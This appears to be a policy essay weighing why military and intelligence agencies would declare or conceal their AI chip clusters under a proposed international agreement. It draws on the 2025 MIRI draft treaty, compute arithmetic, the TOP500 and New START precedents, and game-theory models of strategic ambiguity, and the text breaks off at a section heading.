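# Why Defense Ministries and Intelligence Agencies Would Declare or Conceal Their AI Clusters

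## What declaring a military AI cluster would involve

An AI cluster is a set of specialised AI chips networked so they can work on one task, usually training or running a large AI model. Companies own most of the biggest clusters, but armed forces and intelligence agencies use them too. Several researchers have proposed international agreements under which every state would declare its clusters, meaning it would formally report to other states or an international body what clusters it has and where they are.

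The proposals start from chips because chips are easier to count than software. Training an advanced model takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and only a few companies make them. Leaving military and intelligence clusters out of the count would give a cheating government an obvious place to put forbidden work, but including them would require governments to give potential enemies a list they would normally classify. Defense ministries have faced this choice over missiles, warheads and chemical plants, and most of the evidence on how they make it comes from those cases. No treaty yet requires them to make it for AI.

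### Measuring a cluster

Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100. At its peak this data-center chip performs about 990 × 10¹² operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in AI training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, or FLOP, that go into it:

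training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak performance that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A thousand H100s running at 50% utilisation for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about 70 days on the same thousand chips.

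A state that knows the number, type and peak speed of a rival's chips can estimate the most that the rival could train in a given month. It cannot tell from those figures whether the rival trained anything, because they leave out utilisation and time, which describe how the operators used the hardware. It also needs to know how the chips are connected, because with the training methods of 2025, chips joined by slow cables can run a finished model (inference) but are of little use for training a new one.

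### The 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI, published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such a deal does not exist. Still, the draft is specific enough to show what a defense ministry would have to declare, and by when.

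The threshold for declaring chips is low. The duty covers any set of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents if the chips sit in the same place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the threshold, as does every supercomputer, whatever its purpose.

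Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because anyone who stayed below it would take years to reach the banned scale of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about four years. Their own estimate is two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chip runs twice as fast.

Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state would have to find all its clusters above the threshold, move them into declared facilities and submit a register to the coalition's technical body, an international secretariat with its own inspectors. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and interconnects, along with any serial numbers or other identifiers. States would update it at least every 90 days. They could not split a cluster to escape the rule or spread chips over too many sites to monitor. As a possible alternative,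 Scher and colleagues suggest that states declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30.

A state would also need the technical body's approval to move chips, whether within the country or abroad. It would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, and inspectors could observe the move. Even a broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

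These rules fit armed forces less well than commercial data centers, which seldom move. Read literally, they require a state to declare the cluster on any warship or mobile headquarters that carries three eight-chip servers, and taking those servers out of port may be a transfer that needs two weeks' notice. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notification as soon as practicable, but a routine deployment is unlikely to qualify.

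Under Article X, the technical body passes everything it receives, including declarations and inspection results, to the United States and China, and may not filter any of it. If the United States declared an intelligence agency's cluster, China would see the register entry, and the United States would see China's entries in return. France or India, if they joined, would show their clusters to both countries, but Article X does not guarantee them a view of American or Chinese clusters.

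### Whether military clusters are exempt

The articles on training, consolidation, chip production, use and inspection contain no exemption for military holdings. The duty to declare covers all clusters above the threshold within a state's jurisdiction, and the limits on training bind the state as well as any company on its territory. The technical body may grant carve-outs for activities that its director considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Those carve-outs relax the rules on what a state may train, but the clusters must still be declared.

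Sensitive sites do get a lighter form of verification, the process by which states check each other's compliance. Article VII lets the technical body vary its methods with a site's importance to national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter rules for those who come. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues name intelligence agencies and militaries as the likely users of this provision, because they may not want any monitoring and may own large computers unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues still insist on checking that these computers do no forbidden work, and they worry that other parties may find the special treatment unfair.

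The concession concerns how inspectors check the use of the chips. A codebreaking center would still have to report its address, chip types and serial numbers to the register every 90 days, like a commercial site.

The rules on training are even harder on a secret program. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to report all the training code and data, and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. The draft provides for access logs and safeguards against copying, which the commentary says should protect classified data, among other things. Even with these protections, on-site inspectors representing the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, so neither country could carry out a military training run of this size without the other's consent. An intelligence agency would probably find this requirement harder to accept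 than anything else in the draft, and it goes well beyond admitting that a cluster exists.

### Five steps that a state could take separately

The draft combines several disclosures, some of which would require a state to give up much more than others. A state could make some and refuse the rest.

| Step | What the state discloses | What the 2025 draft would require |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that a cluster exists | That a given ministry or agency has one | Yes, above 16 H100-equivalents |
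| Give its location | The site, or its coordinates | Yes, in the register |
| Give its size | Chip types, quantities, identifiers, interconnects | Yes, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Describe its use | Anything from a general purpose to the code and data | Code and data for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; reports on other work if the technical body asks |
| Admit inspectors | Physical access to the building and the chips | Continuous on-site verification, lighter at sensitive sites |

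Admitting that a cluster exists reveals least when the other side already assumes it does. Few people doubt that the large intelligence services own AI chips. The admission reveals more when it comes from a small agency or a secret program, because it alerts outsiders to an effort they had not suspected.

Declaring a cluster would disclose its location, which an attacker or a spy needs. This may add little for the largest sites, since they are hard to hide from satellites, but it could expose a few racks in a ministry basement that would otherwise be hard to find. Scher and colleagues themselves list easier strikes on the chips by other states in a crisis as an advantage of consolidation.

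If a ministry reports the size of its cluster as 10,000 H100-equivalents, a rival can calculate that the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days at 50% utilisation. Updates every 90 days would show how fast the program is growing. The ministry could publish its chip count as a national total without naming any sites. Other states would then learn its capacity but not which sites to target, though they would have trouble checking the number.

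Descriptions of use vary the most in how much they reveal. A log of workloads gives away more than a label such as "weapons simulation" or "logistics", which gives away little. Article VII permits the technical body to rerun a declared workload and check whether the result matches. To do this, someone outside the agency needs the program and its inputs, or a protected way of running them.

Accepting inspection involves most of the earlier steps, because inspectors have to know where to go and can count what they see. A state can still limit what they learn by using managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits such as shrouded equipment and restricted routes. The draft also provides for challenge inspections of sites that another party suspects, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. However, every member of the coalition's executive council must first consent to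 such an inspection. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

### Where military and intelligence agencies do their computing

Who fills in a declaration would depend on how the agency gets its computing power. Some agencies buy chips and run them in their own secure buildings. Few outsiders know what is in those buildings, so the agency itself would have to supply the entries. A foreign ministry that signed an agreement would have to rely on the agency's account.

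Government laboratories are often more open. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons for the US government and contains tens of thousands of AI-capable chips. The United States voluntarily took the first three steps by disclosing its existence, location and speed, and the machine appears in the published rankings of the world's fastest computers. For the fourth step, the government describes the machine's work only in general terms and keeps the details secret.

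In a classified commercial cloud, a company owns and runs the chips in facilities cut off from the public internet, and the agency rents them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all hold Pentagon cloud contracts that extend to classified work. A chip register could list such a facility without naming its tenant, so the agency might not appear in the register. Checks on how the chips are used would still involve the agency, because the workloads belong to it.

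In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relayed the report, the companies' models already answered questions in classified settings, for example to analyze targets in Iran, but did not learn from the data. Under the plan, a copy of the model would be trained on the classified data in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials intended to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

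If the plan goes ahead, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The trained model, like the files, would then contain secret information, and an inspector who could copy or question it might recover some. Small training runs of this kind could fall below 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft requires no report. Larger runs would require disclosure of the code and data, as well as the foreign signature.

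A data center on a military base need not be a military cluster. In November 2026 the US Army invited private, public and non-profit bodies to lease land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, for "commercial power generation facilities and data centers". It will not consider a data center without its own power supply. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins 2026) refers in its headline to AI data centers on military bases, but the terms it quotes from the solicitation are for commercial ones and do not reserve the computing for the Army. From a satellite, though, such a site would look like a large data center behind a military fence. An agreement with special rules for "military" clusters would have to specify whether the word refers to the land, the owner of the chips or the people who use them. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by putting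 every cluster on the register.

A register by jurisdiction shows where chips are, but their users may be renting them from another country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity would come from rented overseas data centers, and another 7% from smuggled chips, as the Hindustan Times reported in *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The forecast predates new US restrictions of November 2026 and covers all Chinese users, with no separate figure for the armed forces. If the forecast is right, even an accurate and complete register of chips in China would leave out a large part of the capacity Chinese organisations can use.

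### What governments have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, no international agreement obliges a state to declare its military AI clusters. The nearest multilateral text is a non-binding declaration on conduct, which delegates from 85 countries considered at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its 20 points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and risk assessments. Only 35 of the countries signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China, the two largest holders of AI chips, did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible use but fear falling behind. Since the United States and China would not sign non-binding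 principles that involved no inspections, a register of military clusters is unlikely soon.

Washington and Beijing have since begun to talk directly. In late September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese statement uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments expected the next exchange in November.

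The channel is meant for accidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

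More announcements followed in November, but they included few details. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On his return, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

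Bessent was more definite about military use, saying on 20 November that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so for now it rests on one official's account of a conversation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major. Even a firm agreement would govern who makes a decision, so a state could comply without revealing any of its chips.

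The United States has continued to act alone on chips. On 16 November, days before Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 in Florida.

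## The case for concealment

Officials who oppose declaring military clusters may well start by citing the fear of attack and spies, and their agencies classify most things by habit. But the officials would have a case even if nobody could strike a declared site and every inspector were honest. A rival can work out from the register what a ministry is able to do, and then cut off the ministry's supplies or adjust its own plans.

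### What a rival can calculate from the register

Suppose a ministry declares 20,000 H100-equivalents. A rival that assumes 40% utilisation over the 90 days between updates (about 7.8 million seconds) can calculate:

20,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 20 times the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. Researchers convert computation into model size by assuming that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word. At a common ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ministry could train a model with about 700 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. With the same computation, it could instead train a smaller model on more text or a larger model on less.

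The rival can calculate an upper limit without trusting the 40% figure. At full utilisation, which no operator reaches, the chips would perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the period, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. If the register is complete and the ministry rents no computing power elsewhere, the rival can rule out any larger computation.

Knowing a cluster's chip type helps a rival narrow its estimate of the cluster's training speed. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 40,960 processors, each capable of 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*. Together they equal about 9,900 H100s. A rival that knew only this total and assumed 40% utilisation would expect the machine to train at nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In a reported training run it reached 1.54 × 10¹⁸,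 or about 16% of its peak if the run used every processor. LineShine's chips are general-purpose processors, which are harder to keep busy with AI work than specialised ones, so a rival that knew the chip type would have lowered its estimate.

The interconnect entry would suggest what the cluster is for. A ministry that spreads its 20,000 chips over forty bases with ordinary links between them is probably running finished models for units in the field, not training new ones.

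Successive updates would then show the trend. If a ministry reports 20,000, then 26,000, then 34,000 H100-equivalents in consecutive quarters, its stock is growing by about 30% a quarter and doubling about every eight months. If the count stops rising, the rival may suspect a budget cut or a failed supplier. How often inspectors certified chips as destroyed under the draft agreement might also hint at how heavily the ministry uses its hardware.

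The reply is that the most important facts would stay secret. The register would not include how the ministry used its chips, what data it trained on, or its training methods. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that models trained at a given scale rapidly become more capable as algorithms and data improve, so two ministries with identical entries could have very different models. Intelligence services can also estimate the capacity of the largest sites from their buildings and power supply.

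An official would answer that an estimate is worth less to a rival than a confirmed figure. If a rival thinks the ministry has between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, the rival has to plan for 40,000. If the true number is 10,000, the ministry may prefer to leave the rival uncertain.

### Hiding weakness

Acton (2012) argued in *Transparency and Strategic Stability* that openness can in some circumstances weaken deterrence, for example by setting off an arms build-up. People who call for openness in arms control often assume that it makes everyone safer, an assumption Acton criticised in debates about nuclear disarmament.

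*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models one way this can happen. A big power faces a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

The small power does not know what kind of leader it faces. A dove will not attack even an unarmed country, a hawk will attack even one that is probably armed, and an opportunist will attack only if the country is unarmed. Disclosure is dangerous because of the opportunist, who will use an inspection report to pick a safe moment to attack. A small power that cannot hide its weakness therefore has a strong reason to arm.

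If it can hide, the reason is weaker. Since the big power cannot see the weapons, they do not deter it directly, and they only help if war comes. Arming then pays only when:

chance that the program succeeds × value of the weapons in a war × chance of attack > cost of the program

Made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose the small power would lose 100 in an attack, weapons would reduce that loss by 40, and a program costs 10 and succeeds half the time. There is a 40% chance that the big power's leader is a dove, a 40% chance of an opportunist and a 20% chance of a hawk.

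With full disclosure, an unarmed country faces attack from opportunists and hawks, so its expected loss is 60. If it succeeds in arming, it faces only hawks. Trying to arm therefore lowers its expected loss to 46, including the cost of the program, so it will always try.

With full ambiguity, the chance of attack settles at 50% if the opportunists differ enough in eagerness. At that level the weapons save 10 on average, exactly what the program costs, and the small power sometimes doesn't arm. If attacks were more likely, it would always arm, which would deter more opportunists. If they were less likely, it would have no reason to arm, and opportunists would attack.

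Baliga and Sjöström conclude that ambiguity can substitute for weapons. When arming is expensive enough, every type of leader in the big power prefers not to know whether the small power is armed, because the ambiguity makes the small power less likely to arm. In other cases, some opportunists want inspections, but hawks and doves do not, because they would act the same way whatever the inspectors found. A suspicious official could take this as a warning that any rival pressing for a register may be an opportunist.

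The model also explains why a country that has the weapons might hide them. The big power may fear that some governments would pass weapons to terrorists, and it may take an open display as a sign that it faces such a government. Similarly, a government that declared a huge military cluster might convince its rival that it was racing for a decisive advantage.

Baliga and Sjöström give Iraq and Israel as examples. By the late 1990s Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought certainty would embolden his enemies. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied its nuclear arsenal, and its silence may deter attackers without inviting sanctions.

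Iraq is also the obvious counterexample, because the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had. In the model, too, ambiguity leads to mistaken attacks, and the small power can end up worse off than under disclosure. In the made-up example, its expected loss is 50 under ambiguity and 46 under disclosure. If the small power would not have armed even under disclosure, ambiguity doesn't benefit the big power either.

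The argument applies only partly to computing. Chips do not protect a country from invasion the way nuclear weapons might, so a rumour of a large cluster is unlikely to deter many attackers. A ministry also uses its chips every day for translation, logistics or intelligence analysis, and a reputation for having more of them would not help with those tasks. The model suits a middle-sized state facing a superpower better than the United States or China.

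Such a state might also have two enemies to consider. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, modelled a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were becoming strong. Any clear statement of its strength would provoke one of them, so the country may choose to stay vague. Whether this works depends partly on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is. A state could stay vague about server racks in a ministry basement but would struggle to do so about a data center with its own power station.

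### When a hidden capability is worth more than a displayed one

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities. *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' description of their project, defines these as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A state can impress a rival with such an asset only by revealing it, but the rival can then look for a countermeasure.

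Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such assets, but Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, qualify this for long peacetime rivalries, in which governments want political influence as well as an advantage in a possible war. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the capability could be duplicated, because losing it would then matter less, and if the rival may be unable to counter it. By the same logic, a unique asset that a rival could easily counter is worth more hidden.

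An AI cluster fits the definition poorly, because its chips run just as fast after a rival learns of them. What the cluster produces may depend on secrecy, however. If an agency uses it to find flaws in a rival's communications software, the rival can repair the flaws as soon as it knows about them. But a chip register would not list these flaws, which is a good reply to an official who wants to hide the whole building to protect one project inside it.

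The two conditions are still useful for deciding whether to reveal the cluster itself, though the conclusion depends on the country. The United States can replace lost capacity by ordering more chips from American companies, and no rival can easily stop it. It therefore risks little by displaying a machine such as El Capitan, its nuclear-weapons supercomputer. A country that depends on foreign chips risks more, because its suppliers' governments can cut it off and it may be unable to rebuild what it loses.

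Officials would also object to losing control over when to reveal their clusters. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* advises American planners to decide which new technologies to reveal, how much to show and when. A well-timed disclosure can lead a rival to spend on defenses against something it only partly understands. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* examines states that reveal secret capabilities during a crisis, sometimes to substitute for military action, make a confrontation less risky or compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A ministry that reported its clusters every 90 days could no longer wait for a crisis to reveal that they existed. It could still hold back what it had trained on them, and revealing that would probably impress a rival more.

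### Why China withdrew its largest supercomputers from the TOP500

The closest precedent for a register of large computers is the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since 1993. Operators take part voluntarily. They run Linpack, a standard test of speed in the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations, and submit the result with a description of the machine.

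Chinese centers used to compete eagerly. Tianhe-2 led the list from 2013 to 2015, and Sunway TaihuLight led it in 2016 and 2017. Then China's largest new machines stopped appearing, around 2021 according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* and in 2023 according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Smaller and older Chinese machines stayed on the list, and in mid-2022 China still had 173 entries, more than any other country.

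The usual explanation for concealment is fear of US sanctions, in particular the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The strongest evidence that openness carries this risk is the Commerce Department's decision in 2019 to add Sugon to the list. Sugon was one of three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale machines (capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives as one reason that Sugon "has publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users". An official in any country could reasonably conclude that describing a computer's military work could lead to sanctions.

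Direct evidence of China's motive is thinner. In 2022 a Chinese supercomputing scientist, who was not authorised to speak, said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" and blamed trade frictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, wrote at the time that companies which did well on the list risked blacklisting. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said that Chinese colleagues told him they were not permitted to submit results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. The article does not say that they gave a reason. In Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, Dongarra himself speculates that a Chinese machine in first place might prompt the United States to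 restrict technology further.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The United States sanctioned the military university behind the Tianhe machines in February 2015, but China kept submitting results, and TaihuLight took first place the following year. According to an anonymous source in *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, two new exascale machines ran the Linpack test in March 2021. In April the Commerce Department sanctioned seven more Chinese organisations, including the center that housed one of the machines and the company that designed the other's processors. If the source is right, the centers had results ready for the June list and may have withheld them because of the new sanctions. But the source may be wrong, because Dongarra told Ling that the machines had not run the tests.

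The same article suggests another possible motive, that China may have preferred to leak its lead rather than publish figures that an American machine, Frontier, was about to beat. Military secrecy would also explain much of the pattern. *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that China's own national ranking also leaves out its exascale machines. Americans can read that list too, so the omission is consistent with either motive. Some operators in the United States also stay out of the global ranking. Andrew Rohl, director of Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, says in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking* (Liu, 2026) that many AI companies and top defense facilities do not enter because of sensitivity or cost.

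China's return to the top of the list in June 2026 makes the sanctions explanation more plausible. LineShine took first place at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than 20% faster than El Capitan. Its operators had less to lose than their predecessors because the machine runs on Chinese-designed processors and the Commerce Department had already sanctioned the Shenzhen center in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). Soha's *Siêu máy tính Trung Quốc LineShine vượt Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report, relays another reason from Dongarra, that the designers had used no state money and so believed no restriction applied to them. Both explanations may be true if Beijing imposed its ban because of sanctions and the ban covered state-funded machines.

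LineShine's entry also shows how disclosure can expose a weakness. The machine came only fourth on a second test, which uses lower-precision arithmetic closer to that of AI training. It ran 3.6 times as fast as on Linpack, while El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes LineShine's modest gain to its lack of special low-precision hardware. Reuters noted that the machine contains no advanced AI chips, probably because the tools for making them are still under export controls. American officials could thus learn from the entry that some of their restrictions were working.

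It also prompted Jimmy Goodrich, a technology-policy expert at the University of California, to call for tighter US controls on general-purpose processors for China, which he described to Clark in *China takes supercomputer crown from US for first time since 2017* as "a loophole in the current regulations". He was speaking for himself, and the US rule of November 2026 instead addressed the renting of advanced AI chips abroad.

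Fear of sanctions was probably one reason for the withdrawal, but the evidence comes largely from one anonymous scientist, one well-connected American and a newspaper commentary, and China's government has not confirmed it. There is little sign that silence protected the centers. The Commerce Department sanctioned them in 2021 although their new machines had not appeared on the list, and outside scientists used research papers to infer what those machines could do. Nobody can know whether publicity would have made the sanctions harsher.

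A treaty register would expose more than a TOP500 entry does. Serial numbers could help a manufacturer find out who first bought a chip, and so help the US government trace how it reached a Chinese military site. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the November rule requires US suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to five countries where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. A Chinese official could fear that an honest declaration would show the department which routes to close next.

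The best reply is that a treaty, unlike a public ranking, can set terms. Its parties could agree not to use declarations to enforce export controls and to overlook how each party obtained its existing chips. China would still have to trust the United States to keep that promise. The United States has often cited Chinese military computing as a reason for sanctions. It did so most recently in March 2025, when it listed twelve organisations for developing AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to China's military industry, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*.

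### Moving chips in a crisis

The notice and approval that Scher and colleagues would require for chip transfers are mostly paperwork in peacetime. In a crisis, however, a ministry might have only hours to send servers to a regional headquarters or move part of a cluster away from a threatened coast.

Giving notice would also reveal each side's plans to the other. If China asked to move 2,000 chips to a command post opposite Taiwan, American analysts would see the request up to two weeks before the chips arrived. Chinese analysts would have similar warning if the United States sent servers to a base in Japan. Either side could read a routine move as preparation for war. For officials, the approval requirement is worse, because even an innocent delay of a few days might leave a unit without the system it needed.

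The draft's exception for emergencies removes some of the difficulty, but states could disagree about what counts as an emergency. If they used the exception often, inspectors would lose track of the chips.

European governments faced a similar problem with troop movements. Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules, they agreed to announce large exercises 42 days ahead but exempted those held without warning the troops involved. Governments report these exercises when they begin. The problem is easier to solve for chips than for troops, because a ministry can often move the work instead of the hardware, sending a model over a secure network to another declared cluster within hours. That would not help a warship or a headquarters that expected to lose its connection, so the official's objection remains strong for such units.

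### A leader's reason to refuse

Apart from what it might lose by revealing its own clusters, a state that believes it is ahead may refuse to declare them because it does not want to give its rival time to catch up.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance. The agreement would spare each side some surprises without capping its progress. Daley thinks both countries could want it if they expected AI development to continue and if neither believed that a small, temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly. They would also have to expect that a hurried response to a rival's surprise advance would harm them more than hiding their own work could help them.

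If a large enough lead could bring a durable and decisive advantage, the leader would have no incentive to join the agreement, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. Only the state that was behind would welcome it. Daley does not claim to know whether the world is in this situation, but he adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

The leader's choice can be put as a comparison. Let V be the value of turning a temporary lead into a lasting one, p the amount by which secrecy raises the chance of doing so, and C the expected cost of the surprises and emergency responses that mutual warning would prevent. Secrecy is the better choice when:

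p × V > C

A government that thinks a lasting lead in AI would decide the century's balance of power will set V very high. If V is a thousand times C, secrecy is worthwhile once it improves the odds by more than 0.1 percentage points. A small chance of permanent dominance is then enough to justify refusal, so the argument is hard to rebut with evidence about ordinary arms races.

The length of the lead also matters. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead that short looks temporary, so on Daley's conditions both sides should want warning. An official who favours secrecy would reply that six months might be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems able to do AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years.

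A register of clusters would also reveal less than the agreement Daley has in mind. A rival could learn from it that a ministry had the capacity for a large training run, but not that one was about to begin. A leader whose advantage lay in its methods could declare its chips and keep most of that advantage. If its advantage lay in the number of chips, the rival would learn how many it needed to catch up, although buying and installing them could still take years.

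The leader also has to know that it is ahead. Before June 2026, the TOP500 showed the United States comfortably in front, while Dongarra believed that China already had faster machines. A defense ministry that rejects a register to protect its lead is relying on its own estimate of its rival's clusters, which the rival has just as much reason to hide.

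## The case for declaration

The main argument for declaring clusters is reciprocal visibility, in which a state shows its own holdings in exchange for seeing a rival's. A ministry that keeps its clusters secret usually has to accept that its rivals will do the same. A defense planner who wants to know how many chips the other side has may find that knowledge worth the disclosure.

The United States and Russia made a similar trade for twelve years under the New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both sides later stopped exchanging information, so we can compare what American officials expected to lose with what they actually lost.

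### What New START told each side

Under New START, each government gave the other a count of its deployed warheads at each base every six months. These updates went into a shared database, which is the closest thing in arms control to the proposed register of chips. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the database as covering the numbers, types and locations of treaty weapons. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own alphanumeric code, according to a 2010 Senate speech in the Congressional Record, so analysts could follow it from one site to another.

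Between updates, the two governments sent notifications whenever a weapon moved or changed status. According to *Warren Calls For Trump Administration To Act As New START Expires* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, they exchanged more than 25,000 of these before Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, which averages nearly six a day.

Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported. Ten of these could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The host declared how many warheads sat on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count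 them.

Inspecting only ten missiles a year still made false declarations risky. If Russia had overloaded one missile in ten, inspectors choosing at random would have had about a 65% chance of finding an overloaded missile within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The count mattered because a satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile carries. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concludes that the declarations and inspections provided information that national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensing) could not provide alone. A data center poses much the same problem, because satellites show the building, the cooling plant and the power lines but not which chips are inside.

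The two governments showed this information to each other and kept most of it from everyone else. In 2011 the Obama administration said that all the exchanges were classified. *The Importance of Nuclear Transparency* (Reif and Estanislau, 2011) criticised this decision because the earlier START treaty had let the public see more. The decision is encouraging for a defense ministry, which could declare a cluster to one rival without telling journalists, terrorists or a third country. Under the MIRI draft, however, the United States and China would both see every entry.

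### What commanders expected to lose

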